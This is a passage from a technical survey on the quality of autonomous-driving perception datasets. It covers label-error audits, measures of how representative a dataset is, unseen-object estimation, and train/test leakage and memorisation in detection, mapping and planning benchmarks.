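The same idea can correct positions. Justo Miro and colleagues search for a path on which each vehicle turns and accelerates smoothly. They move every lidar point to where it would have been at the frame's stated time, then shift each vehicle's box to fit these points. The corrected boxes contained 17.5% more of the points in Argoverse 2 and 30.5% more in MAN TruckScenes. The method needs the exact time of every lidar point, which many datasets don't publish.

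A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can check a suspicious box in place of a person. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) first used a detector to find where its output differed from KITTI's labels. It then gave the model a crop of each image and asked whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well. In tests with artificial errors, GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes it checked but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. An adapted version of the smaller Llama model caught 97% and 90% respectively. Newer models may well need less adaptation.

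Artificial errors are easier to find than real ones. When roughly 30% of the labels had artificial errors, 94% of the labels the adapted model flagged were wrong. It flagged 71 of the original KITTI labels, of which 39 (55%) were real errors. Many of these labels marked completely hidden objects. The percentage is lower partly because false alarms make up more of the list when real errors are rare. Automatic deletion can also remove good labels, as in the artificial test, where the system removed 696 of 758 bad labels but also 46 good ones. Vasa and colleagues observe that such good labels often belong to rare or difficult cases, so losing them makes a test set easier.

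### When the labels and the detector miss the same people

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, but the labels omit 200 who are hard to see. A detector misses 98 of the 9,800 labelled pedestrians and 60 of the 200 unlabelled ones.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 9,800 | 98 | 1.0% |
| Omitted | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 158 | 1.58% |

The tester reports a miss rate of 1.0%, but the true rate is 1.58%. The detector also found 140 pedestrians who are missing from the labels, and the test counts them as false alarms. A developer who raises the confidence threshold to remove these "false alarms" will make the detector worse at finding people who are hard to see.

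The measured miss rate is too low because the pedestrians whom the annotators overlooked are also hard for the detector to find. If the labels had left out 200 pedestrians at random, the detector would have missed about 1.58% of them too, and the measured rate would have been about right.

Labels from a similar model make this overlap worse. In the extreme case, the developer labels the test set with the same detector she is testing. The detector's output then matches the labels perfectly, so its measured miss rate is zero no matter how many people it overlooks. Labels from a different network can produce nearly the same result if both networks use the same sensors or learned from the same faulty labels.

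Lee and colleagues show that such shared mistakes are likely for pedestrians with few lidar points. In nuScenes, 79% of labelled pedestrians have at most 15 points. The automatic labeller found 96% to 99% of pedestrians with more than that, but many of the others had too few points for it to work with. A lidar detector would have trouble with the same people, and the problem is visible only because human annotators had labelled them. An older method that fits a box tightly around the available points did better on sparse pedestrians, and adding it as a fallback raised average precision for pedestrians from 46.7% to 62.0%.

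Ranking by disagreement between the two models misses the mistakes they share. Vasa and colleagues warn that a network can learn a consistent labelling error as if it were a real feature, and the error then no longer stands out.

Human review is of limited help. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes on KITTI images. Without guidance, people edited fewer boxes where the detector was more uncertain, although those boxes needed the most correction. Colouring the borders by uncertainty reversed this pattern, but the average overlap with carefully corrected boxes rose only from 88.3% to 89.0%, though people also worked about 7% faster. The colours also can't draw attention to a pedestrian for whom the detector drew no box.

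Reference labels are better when they use information that the detector lacks. Annotators can watch later frames, in which a pedestrian hidden behind a van has stepped out, or use another sensor. They should also label at least part of the test set without seeing any model's suggestions.

### Planning an audit

An auditor should draw random frames rather than random labels, because a sample of existing labels can't contain a missing one. The usual formula gives the sample size needed to estimate an omission rate p to within e, with 95% confidence:

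n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

She needs about 3,000 pedestrians, or 600 frames with five pedestrians each, to measure an expected error rate of 2% with a margin of half a percentage point. But errors tend to cluster, because a tired annotator or a dirty lens affects all the labels in a frame. If the correlation between errors in the same frame is 0.1, the sample must be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large, or about 4,200 pedestrians in 840 frames. The frames should come from as many drives as possible. The published margins for the KITTI review, about one percentage point either way, are probably too narrow because they appear to have been calculated as if every object were independent.

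Two people then label the sample without seeing the existing labels, and a third settles their differences. In the example above, they would find about 84 omitted pedestrians, of whom the detector would miss about 25, or 30%. The corrected miss rate is

0.98 × 1.0% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%

Allowing for sampling error in all three estimates, the true rate is probably between about 1.2% and 1.9%. This is precise enough to reject the claimed 1.0%. Labelling the sample to the most thorough standard in the 2025 KITTI audit, which took almost four minutes per box, would take roughly 270 hours.

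The auditor should use this random sample to estimate how many of the dataset's labels are wrong, and keep it separate from any ranked list of suspicious labels, which helps to find errors to repair. If 57% of the cases on such a list are errors, that doesn't mean 57% of the dataset is wrong.

The developer should first correct errors with a common cause, such as wrong lidar timing, because one correction can fix thousands of boxes. The next priority is missing or misplaced labels in the test set for pedestrians and cyclists close enough to matter for braking. After that, the developer can review cases where the labels disagree with a detector that differs as much as possible from the one under test, and then check the rare classes in the training set.

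The test set is usually the best place to start, since it is smaller and its errors directly affect the reported result. When Vasa and colleagues added errors to about 30% of their KITTI test labels, the same detector's average recall fell from 54% to 36%. Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted Argoverse 2 test boxes by amounts similar to the errors they had measured, and a detector's average precision fell from 30.5% to 26.0%, a drop about twice the size of its lead over an earlier detector. A test set that omits 2% of pedestrians is not accurate enough to show a miss rate below 1%.

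Training can tolerate some random errors. Schubert and colleagues cite experiments in which detectors lost little performance when some of the training labels were missing. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the network learns them. If the training labels always omit seated people or put fast cars a metre too far back, correcting them is more urgent than correcting scattered mistakes in the test set. If the test labels have the same fault, the developer must correct both sets, because a network trained only on corrected labels would score worse against the faulty test labels even though it had improved.

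## Measuring what a dataset contains and what it lacks

Once the labels are reasonably accurate, a developer can count what they describe and compare the counts with what the vehicle will meet on the roads where it will drive. The simplest way to describe the dataset is to count each condition, such as night, rain or cyclists. The developer should count encounters rather than frames.

Counts for single conditions can hide a gap. Suppose that a taxi service has 40% of its encounters at night and 20% in rain, and that its test set has exactly the same shares. The combinations might still look like this:

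| | Road | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 50% | 41% |
| Day, rain | 10% | 19% |
| Night, dry | 30% | 39% |
| Night, rain | 10% | 1% |

The test set has a tenth of the rainy-night encounters it should have, and the developer can discover this only by counting combinations. Few datasets could fill all 5,760 cells of the grid described earlier, but she can at least count the pairs and triples identified in her hazard analysis.

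It is harder to measure how often conditions occur on the road than in the test set. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, cite a framework that draws on OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. These sources rarely count what a vehicle encounters. A weather station records hours of rain, but not how many pedestrians a car meets in those hours, when fewer people may be out walking. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) estimates an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data, so the estimate has the same gaps as the recordings. The paper states that a fully faithful reconstruction isn't always possible.

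### Putting a number on the difference

The easiest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Here it is 18%, so 18% of the test encounters would have to move to another row to match the distribution on the road.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives more weight to conditions that are common on the road but scarce in the data. If qᵢ is the road's share of condition i and pᵢ the test set's share, it is

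Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the four rows of the table, this gives 0.14 − 0.09 − 0.11 + 0.33 = 0.27 bits. The largest term comes from rainy nights. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.17 bits, because the divergence depends on their order. If the test set had no rainy nights, the divergence would be infinite. An infinite value is a useful warning when one condition is missing, but a detailed grid nearly always has some empty cells, so the divergence would be infinite for almost every real dataset.

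The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem. The developer averages the two distributions, takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average, and then averages the two results. The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it lies between 0 and 1 when the logarithms are to base 2. In the example it is 0.05. It would rise only to 0.07 if the dataset lost its last rainy nights while the overall shares of night and rain stayed the same, so a low value doesn't rule out a missing condition.

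These measures ignore how similar two categories are. A pedestrian at 30 metres is as different from one at 35 metres as from one at 200 metres if the three fall into separate bins. The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account. It treats the distributions as two piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

W = min Σ dᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ

where tᵢⱼ is the share moved from place i to place j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Suppose that half the pedestrians in a test set are 10 metres away and half are 30 metres away, while on the road half are at 10 metres and half at 50. The cheapest plan moves half the pedestrians by 20 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 10 metres. With several variables, the developer must also decide how many metres count as much as, say, one second of warning time.

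No formula shows how large a difference is acceptable. Some of it is due to chance, since a random sample of 100 encounters from the road in the table would typically have a total variation distance of about 6% from the road itself. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a study of collision avoidance in aircraft, first checks that each part of the ODD has enough data. It then applies the Kullback-Leibler divergence and Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, but interprets the results using only general ranges. The study proposes tighter tolerances for parameters that matter more to safety, and calls them a precondition for a formal certification argument. Until such limits exist, a developer should report which rows account for the difference as well as the total, because too few rainy nights can add as much to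 the total variation distance as too much daytime drizzle while posing a different risk.

### Where the objects are

Most safety questions about perception also depend on how far away the objects are. Liu and colleagues plotted the labelled objects in six major datasets by distance. In KITTI and nuScenes, most objects are close to the car. Waymo Open's are mostly at short to middle distances, while objects in ONCE, a large Chinese dataset, are spread more evenly. Argoverse 2 and Zenseact Open have the longest range, with some labelled objects more than 200 metres away.

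The number of objects per frame also varies. Many Waymo Open frames have fewer than 50 objects, while Argoverse 2 frames most often have around 70. Liu and colleagues take the higher counts as a sign of more complex scenes. Part of the difference may come from the labelling range, since annotators who label out to 200 metres will find more objects on the same street.

Their survey also shows that recording locations are concentrated in a few countries. Of the 191 datasets they mapped, 35 came from simulators. Of the other 156, 80, or about half, came from the United States, Germany and China.

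Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023) compared object distances with braking distances in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, an AI safety workshop paper on datasets for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They assumed a stationary obstacle, a dry road, braking at 7 metres per second squared and no reaction time. The last column of the table instead uses the assumptions from the earlier wet-road example.

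| Speed | Dry road, no reaction time | Wet road, half-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 31 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 93 m | 181 m |

Diviš and colleagues found that most of the six datasets they examined lack labelled objects at longer distances. They give the range of Waymo Open's lidar data as 75 metres, which is enough for city speeds but too short to test motorway braking, even under the dry-road assumptions. They propose calculating average precision separately for objects beyond each braking distance, then averaging the results. The separate figures are more useful to a safety engineer than their average, in which good results in town could offset poor results on the motorway.

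The paper also describes four automatic checks:

- A box whose area is zero, or larger than the image, must be wrong.
- A box whose size doesn't fit its distance is suspicious. The expected size comes from a curve fitted separately for each dataset and class.
- Two boxes that overlap heavily may be duplicates, or may reflect inconsistent labelling.
- A sequence in which almost no pixels move probably shows the car standing in traffic, so its frames are nearly identical.

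The last check flagged 9.55% of nuScenes. Diviš and colleagues suggest removing the flagged sequences. Removing them may save training time, but waiting at junctions is part of ordinary driving, so it seems better to keep them in a test set and count each person once. They also found that 99.8% of objects lie in the lower half of the image, and suggest that detectors could save time by processing a smaller area. This could be risky for trucks, since low bridges and overhanging branches would appear in the upper half.

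Their standard for a good distribution is also debatable. They argue that object sizes and distances should be uniformly distributed, and measure how far each dataset departs from this using the Wasserstein distance. For pedestrian distances, the results range from 0.60 for Lyft's dataset to 0.89 for KITTI. A uniform spread is a reasonable aim for training data or for testing perception at every distance. But pedestrians on real streets aren't spread evenly, so a perfectly representative dataset would also score badly.

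### What the metadata leave out

A developer can count only what someone has recorded in the dataset's metadata. If the metadata has no field for wet leaves on the road or a person carrying a ladder, the developer can't use it to find out whether the dataset contains either.

Embeddings can partly fill this gap. A neural network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The developer computes embeddings for the dataset and for a large sample of unlabelled driving from the planned area, then looks for groups of images in the sample that have no close neighbour in the dataset. A person has to look at each group to find out what it contains, because embeddings don't label the content. The method also depends on the network. If the network gives people with and without ladders nearly the same embedding,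 the method won't reveal that the dataset lacks people with ladders.

Models that handle both images and text can help identify what a dataset lacks. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner, 2026) describes a system called AIDE, which uses such a model to look for gaps in a dataset, then retrains the detector and checks whether the retraining worked.

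Bally and colleagues built software that selects data inside the recording car. One rule selects braking in the dark, and another keeps frames in which a detector finds a person or a bicycle. This saves storage and labelling, but the saved frames don't show how often events happen on the road. The second rule also leaves out people whom the detector missed. To measure the distribution, the developer needs a log of all the driving or a random sample of it, kept separately from the selected frames.

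### What a skewed benchmark can hide

Research on nuScenes shows the risk of not checking the mix of situations in a benchmark. Many researchers used the dataset to test planners, the programs that decide where the car should go. In an "open-loop" test, the planner proposes a path for the next three seconds but never controls the car, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. A good score for a planner that uses camera images seems to show that its perception works too.

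In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that used no cameras or lidar. Its input was 21 numbers encoding the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that also used cameras. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819.

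This comparison favoured the simple planner. Its inputs included the path the human driver had just taken and a command derived from the car's recorded future movement. "Turn left" meant that the car would move more than two metres to the left within three seconds. Other planners used the same kind of command. The simple planner's error was still only 0.35 metres without the command.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path, tested several planners with the same scoring program, and measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. "Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning.

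| Planner | Camera images | Own motion | Average error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the same speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, a small network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Blank | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

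With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its average error rose by only 9 centimetres. When Li and colleagues kept the original images but set VAD's speed input to zero, the error rose to more than 6 metres.

The main reason was that the car drove straight in 73.9% of the data, where continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. The choice of measure also mattered, since both camera-based planners stayed on the road more reliably than Ego-MLP. Road-edge crossings are an imperfect measure too, because a planner that keeps the car stationary will score well.

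The mix of situations in a test could also make an improved planner look worse. Li and colleagues trained one of their own planners to recognise the road layout. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. With the same collision rates in turns and on straight roads, the new version would have had the lower overall rate if turns had made up more than about 26% of the scenes.

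Researchers disagreed about the remedy. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are fast and useful, and attributes their problems to the distribution of the test data and the choice of metrics. This seems right about the data distribution. But even a balanced open-loop test can't show whether a planner would recover from its own small errors, because the recording follows the human's drive whatever the planner does.

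Later work uses a wider range of tests. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) scores turns and straight driving separately on nuScenes and tests the effect of corrupted speed readings. It repeats the corruption test on NAVSIM, a newer benchmark based on real recordings, and on Bench2Drive, where the planner drives a simulated car and its decisions affect what happens next. The paper still presents its lowest average error on nuScenes as a main result.

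### Scoring representativeness

For nuScenes, a count of turns was enough to find the problem. Researchers have also tried to measure representativeness more generally.

**The scenario representativeness metric.** At the Dutch research organisation TNO, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, developed a score for test scenarios that a program generates from recorded traffic. It needs the recorded scenarios used to build the generator (X), other recorded scenarios held back from it (Z), and the generated ones (G). With W as the Wasserstein distance, the score is

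W(Z, G) + β [W(Z, G) − W(X, G)]

and lower is better. The first term measures how far the generated scenarios are from real ones that the generator has never used. The second adds a penalty when they are closer to X than to Z, a sign that the generator is mostly copying. The weight β is 0.25.

De Gelder and colleagues used 63 hours of data from 20 drivers on a set route, mostly motorway. In 1,150 scenarios, the vehicle ahead slowed down. They described each scenario with 53 numbers: the leading vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the time gap to the car behind, and the duration. They compressed these to four numbers and generated 10,000 new scenarios, which scored 0.84 on the metric, where lower is better. Drawing from the recorded scenarios scored 0.97. A common shortcut, which assumes that speed always follows a smooth standard curve, scored 2.65 with the same statistical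 method. To check the metric, they also created data from a known distribution. The score's correlation with the true distance was 0.99 for both braking and cut-in scenarios. Without the penalty, it was 0.97 for braking and 0.82 for cut-ins.

A score of 0.84 has no meaning by itself, because it depends on how the developer scales the variables. Developers can use it to tell which of two generators is better on the same data. All three sets come from the same 63 hours of driving, so the score can't show that those hours lacked emergency braking or snow. The 53 numbers describe movement, but a perception developer would also need to include lighting, clothing and how much of a person is hidden.

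**OASISS.** The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) introduced a method, developed with the driving-software company Wayve, for comparing a developer's scenarios with conditions in the place of use. The first step is to check whether the scenarios include every condition the vehicle may meet, even those outside the ODD, such as occasional snow in London. The second is to compare how often conditions occur. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe this as measuring the similarity between the proportions of conditions in the scenarios and those in the place of use, based on ISO's standard list of conditions. In the third step, the developer may argue that the system is safe despite any shortfall.

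Suppose it rains during 10% of the driving in a city but in only 2% of the dataset's scenarios. The dataset passes the first step because it includes rain, but it falls short on the second. The developer could then present separate test results for rain as evidence that the system is safe. This flexibility is sensible, but the outcome then depends heavily on who judges the argument. The second step also has a statistical weakness because it relies on the available road data being representative of the place where the system will be used.

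**An interval in place of a single score.** Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues try to correct this weakness. Their inputs are the number of scenarios in each category, a sample of road observations, and a prior guess about the road. The estimated road share of category i is

(n₀yᵢ + kᵢ) / (n₀ + n)

where kᵢ of the n road observations fall in the category, yᵢ is the guessed share, and n₀ is the number of observations that the guess is worth. Since nobody knows the right n₀, they use a range. This gives a range of road shares and therefore a range of distances between the road and the scenarios.

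For example, if 5 of 50 road encounters happened on rainy nights and the guess was 20%, the estimate is 10.9% when n₀ is 5 and 12.9% when n₀ is 20. With 500 of 5,000 encounters, both estimates are about 10.0%. The range between the estimates reflects only uncertainty about how much weight the guess deserves. It leaves out chance variation in the sample, which makes 5 out of 50 compatible with a true share from about 3% to 22%. The full method describes this variation with a probability distribution, but the paper's worked example uses only the average estimates, so its interval is too narrow.

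That example sorts 1,600 artificial scenarios, in which difficult conditions are deliberately too common, into 32 categories defined by five factors with two values each. The reported total variation distance is between 0.1% and 0.5%, and the paper concludes that the scenarios are highly representative. However, the reported distances grow in proportion to n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600), which is what would happen if the scenarios' own counts had also been used as the road observations. In that case, the close match results from using the same data on both sides of the comparison. If the road has the mix of conditions that the paper assumes as its prior, the stated oversampling produces a distance of about 11%.

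The interval method is still useful when road data are scarce, as long as those data come from a separate source. It assumes that observations are independent, and with many more factors, most categories would contain little except the prior guess. It also covers only conditions inside the ODD, so unlike OASISS, it would leave out the London snow.

### Estimating what has never appeared

All these measures need a list of categories, and none can include a kind of object that nobody has thought of. A statistical rule by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives an estimate of how often such objects will turn up. The probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind is roughly

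N₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a developer has recorded 50,000 encounters and 40 kinds of object appear exactly once, about 40 / 50,000 = 0.08% of future encounters will be with kinds that are not in the data. That is one in 1,250. A fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 800 of them daily.

If an encounter picked at random from the 50,000 had come last, it would have been the first of its kind only if no other encounter was of that kind. This is true of 40 of the 50,000.

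The estimate has a margin of error. If another 20 kinds had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a range of about 0.045% to 0.115%. The rule also rests on assumptions that driving data often violate:

- **Future encounters come from the same distribution.** A figure from Phoenix doesn't apply to Oslo, and one from 2019 would have missed new kinds of electric scooter.
- **Encounters are independent.** If a car passes a circus with five camels, "camel" appears five times and doesn't count towards N₁, although the car met camels on only one occasion. This makes the estimate too low. The developer can instead count the kinds that appeared on only one drive. If there are 60 of these in 1,000 drives, the next drive should bring about 0.06 new kinds on average.
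- **The recordings are unselected.** Software that saves unusual scenes and discards ordinary ones makes rare kinds look more common than they are.
- **The kinds are well defined and the labels are right.** Splitting "animal" into species will usually raise N₁. A misspelt label also creates a false new kind, while annotators who put every strange object under "other" hide real ones.

The rule doesn't show what the unseen objects are, how many kinds there are, or how dangerous they might be. One missing kind that makes up 0.08% of encounters gives the same figure as 800 kinds that each make up 0.0001%. The single kind would probably turn up within days of further recording, but most of the 800 would not appear even if the developer collected ten times as much data. An unseen kind also doesn't always lead to a missed detection, since a lidar may register a camel as an obstacle even if the network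 has no camel class.

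## Keeping test data separate from training data

Even a test set with accurate labels and the right mix of conditions can overstate a system's performance if the system trained on nearly the same scenes. In ISO/PAS 8800's terms, such a test set lacks independence.

The simplest way to make a test set is to pool all the frames and set some aside at random. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker, one of whom had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly put 70% into training and 30% into validation. Suppose a developer does this with nuScenes, where labelled frames are half a second apart. Each of a test frame's two neighbours has a 70% chance of landing in the training set, so there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one does.

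Splitting by whole drives solves this problem, but cars repeat routes. A second drive down the same street passes the same buildings, signs and lane markings, and often the same parked cars.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much copies of test images in the training data can inflate a detector's score. They used Cirrus, a dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places in Silicon Valley. A detector trained on five sequences had an average precision of 48.6% on the other two. When they replaced some of the training images with copies of 10% of the test images, average precision rose to 59.5%. With all the test images in the training set, it reached 83.5%.

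The researchers also searched for near-duplicates with perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when an image is resized or slightly recoloured. The distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ, and images at distance 0 look almost identical. Between the Cirrus training and test images, 47 pairs had a distance of 10 or less, and none was below 4. For KITTI, the researchers put the first 5,231 labelled images into a training set and the other 2,250 into a test set. Between these sets, 27,369 pairs had a distance of 10 or less, including 851 at distance 0. As a share of all possible pairs, that is about 400 times the rate in Cirrus.

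The paper concludes that KITTI has a leakage problem, but its evidence concerns only this split by file number, not KITTI's official test images, which are a separate set. One near-identical pair had the file numbers 1453 and 5442, so images from the same drive aren't numbered consecutively, and splitting by file number worked much like splitting at random.

The same paper proposes another check, in which the developer copies 10% and then 20% of the test images into the training set. If either step raises the score by 5% or less, the split probably had leakage already. On KITTI, the steps raised average precision by only 0.5% and 1.2%. But the detector started at 85.2%, which left little room for improvement, so an easy test set could fail this check without any leakage. Comparing hashes takes less computation and shows which images to move.

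Hashes miss some overlap too. One interviewed engineer found recordings of the same place taken from different directions, which look different as images. A developer needs GPS positions or embeddings to find these.

### What each kind of split can show

| Kept apart | A good score is evidence that the system works on | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Other moments of the same drives | Nearly everything |
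| Drives | New drives on familiar streets | Streets, parked cars, that day's weather |
| Days | Familiar streets on another day | Buildings, road layout, some parked cars |
| Places | New streets in familiar cities | Local road design, signs, climate |
| Cities | New cities | The recording vehicle, perhaps the country |
| Vehicles | Another car with similar sensors | Places and conditions |
| Seasons | Familiar streets in another season | Places and the recording vehicle |

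A developer can combine these. To support a claim about new streets in winter, she must keep both the test streets and winter driving out of the training data.

The right split depends on where the vehicle will drive, and it isn't always the strictest one. If a robotaxi will only drive on streets its developer has recorded, it is fair to test it on recordings of those streets from days not in the training data. The same test would be misleading for a car sold across a continent.

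### Networks that memorise maps

Research on online mapping shows how much the choice of split matters. An online mapping network draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor readings, without a stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that most nuScenes test frames were within 5 metres of a training frame. The dataset's creators had designed the split for object detection and separated the data by time. Lilja and colleagues made new splits in which the training and test data came from separate areas of the same cities, and others in which they came from separate cities. The table shows the average precision of MapTRv2, a leading method.

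| Dataset | Test frames within 5 m of training | Original split | New areas | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 72.7% | 26.2% | 21.4% |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 65.3% | 55.2% | 45.5% |

Each column uses different test frames, so some of the drop could come from harder streets. Another experiment is stronger evidence of memorisation. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 percentage points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new areas. Networks trained on the original split also drew road edges that trucks and barriers completely hid from the cameras.

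The ranking of methods stayed largely the same in new areas, although StreamMapNet overtook MapTRv2 in new Argoverse 2 cities, 46.6% to 45.5%. Conclusions about design choices changed more. GKT and BEVFormer are both techniques for turning camera images into a top-down view. GKT scored higher on the original nuScenes split, 48.8% to 47.8%, but lower in new areas, 19.0% to 20.6%. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well added 3.2 points on the original split but brought no significant gain in new areas.

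A new area also has new road shapes, and a network may do badly because it has never trained on a similar junction. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated the two effects. They divided validation frames into those within 5 metres of a training frame and those farther away, then matched the groups so that their road shapes were equally familiar. Their score for memorised places is

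(M_far − M_near) / M_near

where M is the median error in the shape of the predicted lines. For MapTRv2, the error was 25% larger far from the training frames on nuScenes and 7% larger on Argoverse 2. For another method, MapQR, the figures were 57% and 14%.

Road shape mattered too. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with how unfamiliar the road shape was (0.57) than with distance from the training data (0.38). When Hubbertz and colleagues split Argoverse 2 to make the road shapes in the training and test data as different as possible, MapTRv2 scored 34.1%, compared with 49.5% and 57.6% on two geographic splits. A developer who wants to test unfamiliar junctions therefore has to check for them directly.

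Researchers have been slow to switch to geographic splits. *Polymap* (2025) notes that most mapping methods still used the original nuScenes split, although newer work such as *D2HDMap* (2026) uses a geographic one.

### The dispute over driving benchmarks

It is less clear how much planners benefit from memorised places. In NAVSIM, a planner proposes a four-second path from real sensor data and gets a score out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version were within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each planner once on the original split and once on a geographic split, then compared the two trained planners on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on.

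| Planner | Sensors | Original split | Geographic split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

The difference was largest at places where the original training data included a drive within 5 metres in the same direction. For DiffusionDrive, it was 6.9 points there and 0.7 elsewhere. This is good evidence of memorisation, because a general difference in the quality of the training data should affect both groups.

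Testing the versions on the same scenes was important. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own split's test set, LTF lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two test sets contained different mixes of scenes. A developer who compared only those scores could have missed the leakage.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached the opposite conclusion. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIM's second version rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two towns from the training data for the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive, and the success rate there rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

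Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with different planners on the first version of NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. Ego-MLP, which can't recognise a place, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memorised places probably don't explain the whole drop. The two experiments may disagree because they used different benchmarks. The second version of NAVSIM adds artificial images from positions off the recorded path, where memorised views may help less. Nobody has tested this explanation properly. A geographic test set for the second version would need new artificial images, which take one to two hours of computing per scene.

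Löwens and colleagues also showed how much knowing a place can help a planner. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives within 20 metres. It scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 using cameras and 72.9 using neither. The stored features contained the road layout but not the current traffic, so a planner can do well on this benchmark while barely reacting to other road users. A geographic split wouldn't correct that. On Bench2Drive, which has longer drives and more interaction, the same change reduced the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7.

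Leakage may also affect object detection. When Poh and colleagues trained and tested SparseDrive, which combines detection, mapping and planning, on a geographic nuScenes split, its detection score fell from 41.8% to 32.8%. The test scenes differed, so leakage may explain only part of the drop. *Polymap*, however, argues that overlapping places do no harm in object detection, because different objects appear on the same road at different times.

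### Overused tests and pretrained networks

Leakage can also enter through a component that someone else trained. Some detectors first use a depth network to turn a camera image into an artificial lidar point cloud. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, found that the usual depth network had been trained on 1,226 of the 3,769 images in a common KITTI validation set. With a depth network trained on the same overlapping data, the detector PatchNet scored 18.2% on validation but 8.7% on the official test set. When they retrained the depth network without images from within 200 metres of the detection data, the validation score fell to 10.6% and the test score to 7.4%. The remaining gap between the two scores may come from similar-looking streets.

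**Repeated tuning.** A developer can overfit to a test set without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a true recall of 90%, and she tests them on 1,000 independent pedestrians. Each result has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, and the best of 100 would score about 92.4%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it can still exceed the gap between two published methods. Uřičář and colleagues point out that researchers report the selected models and leave out the failed attempts.

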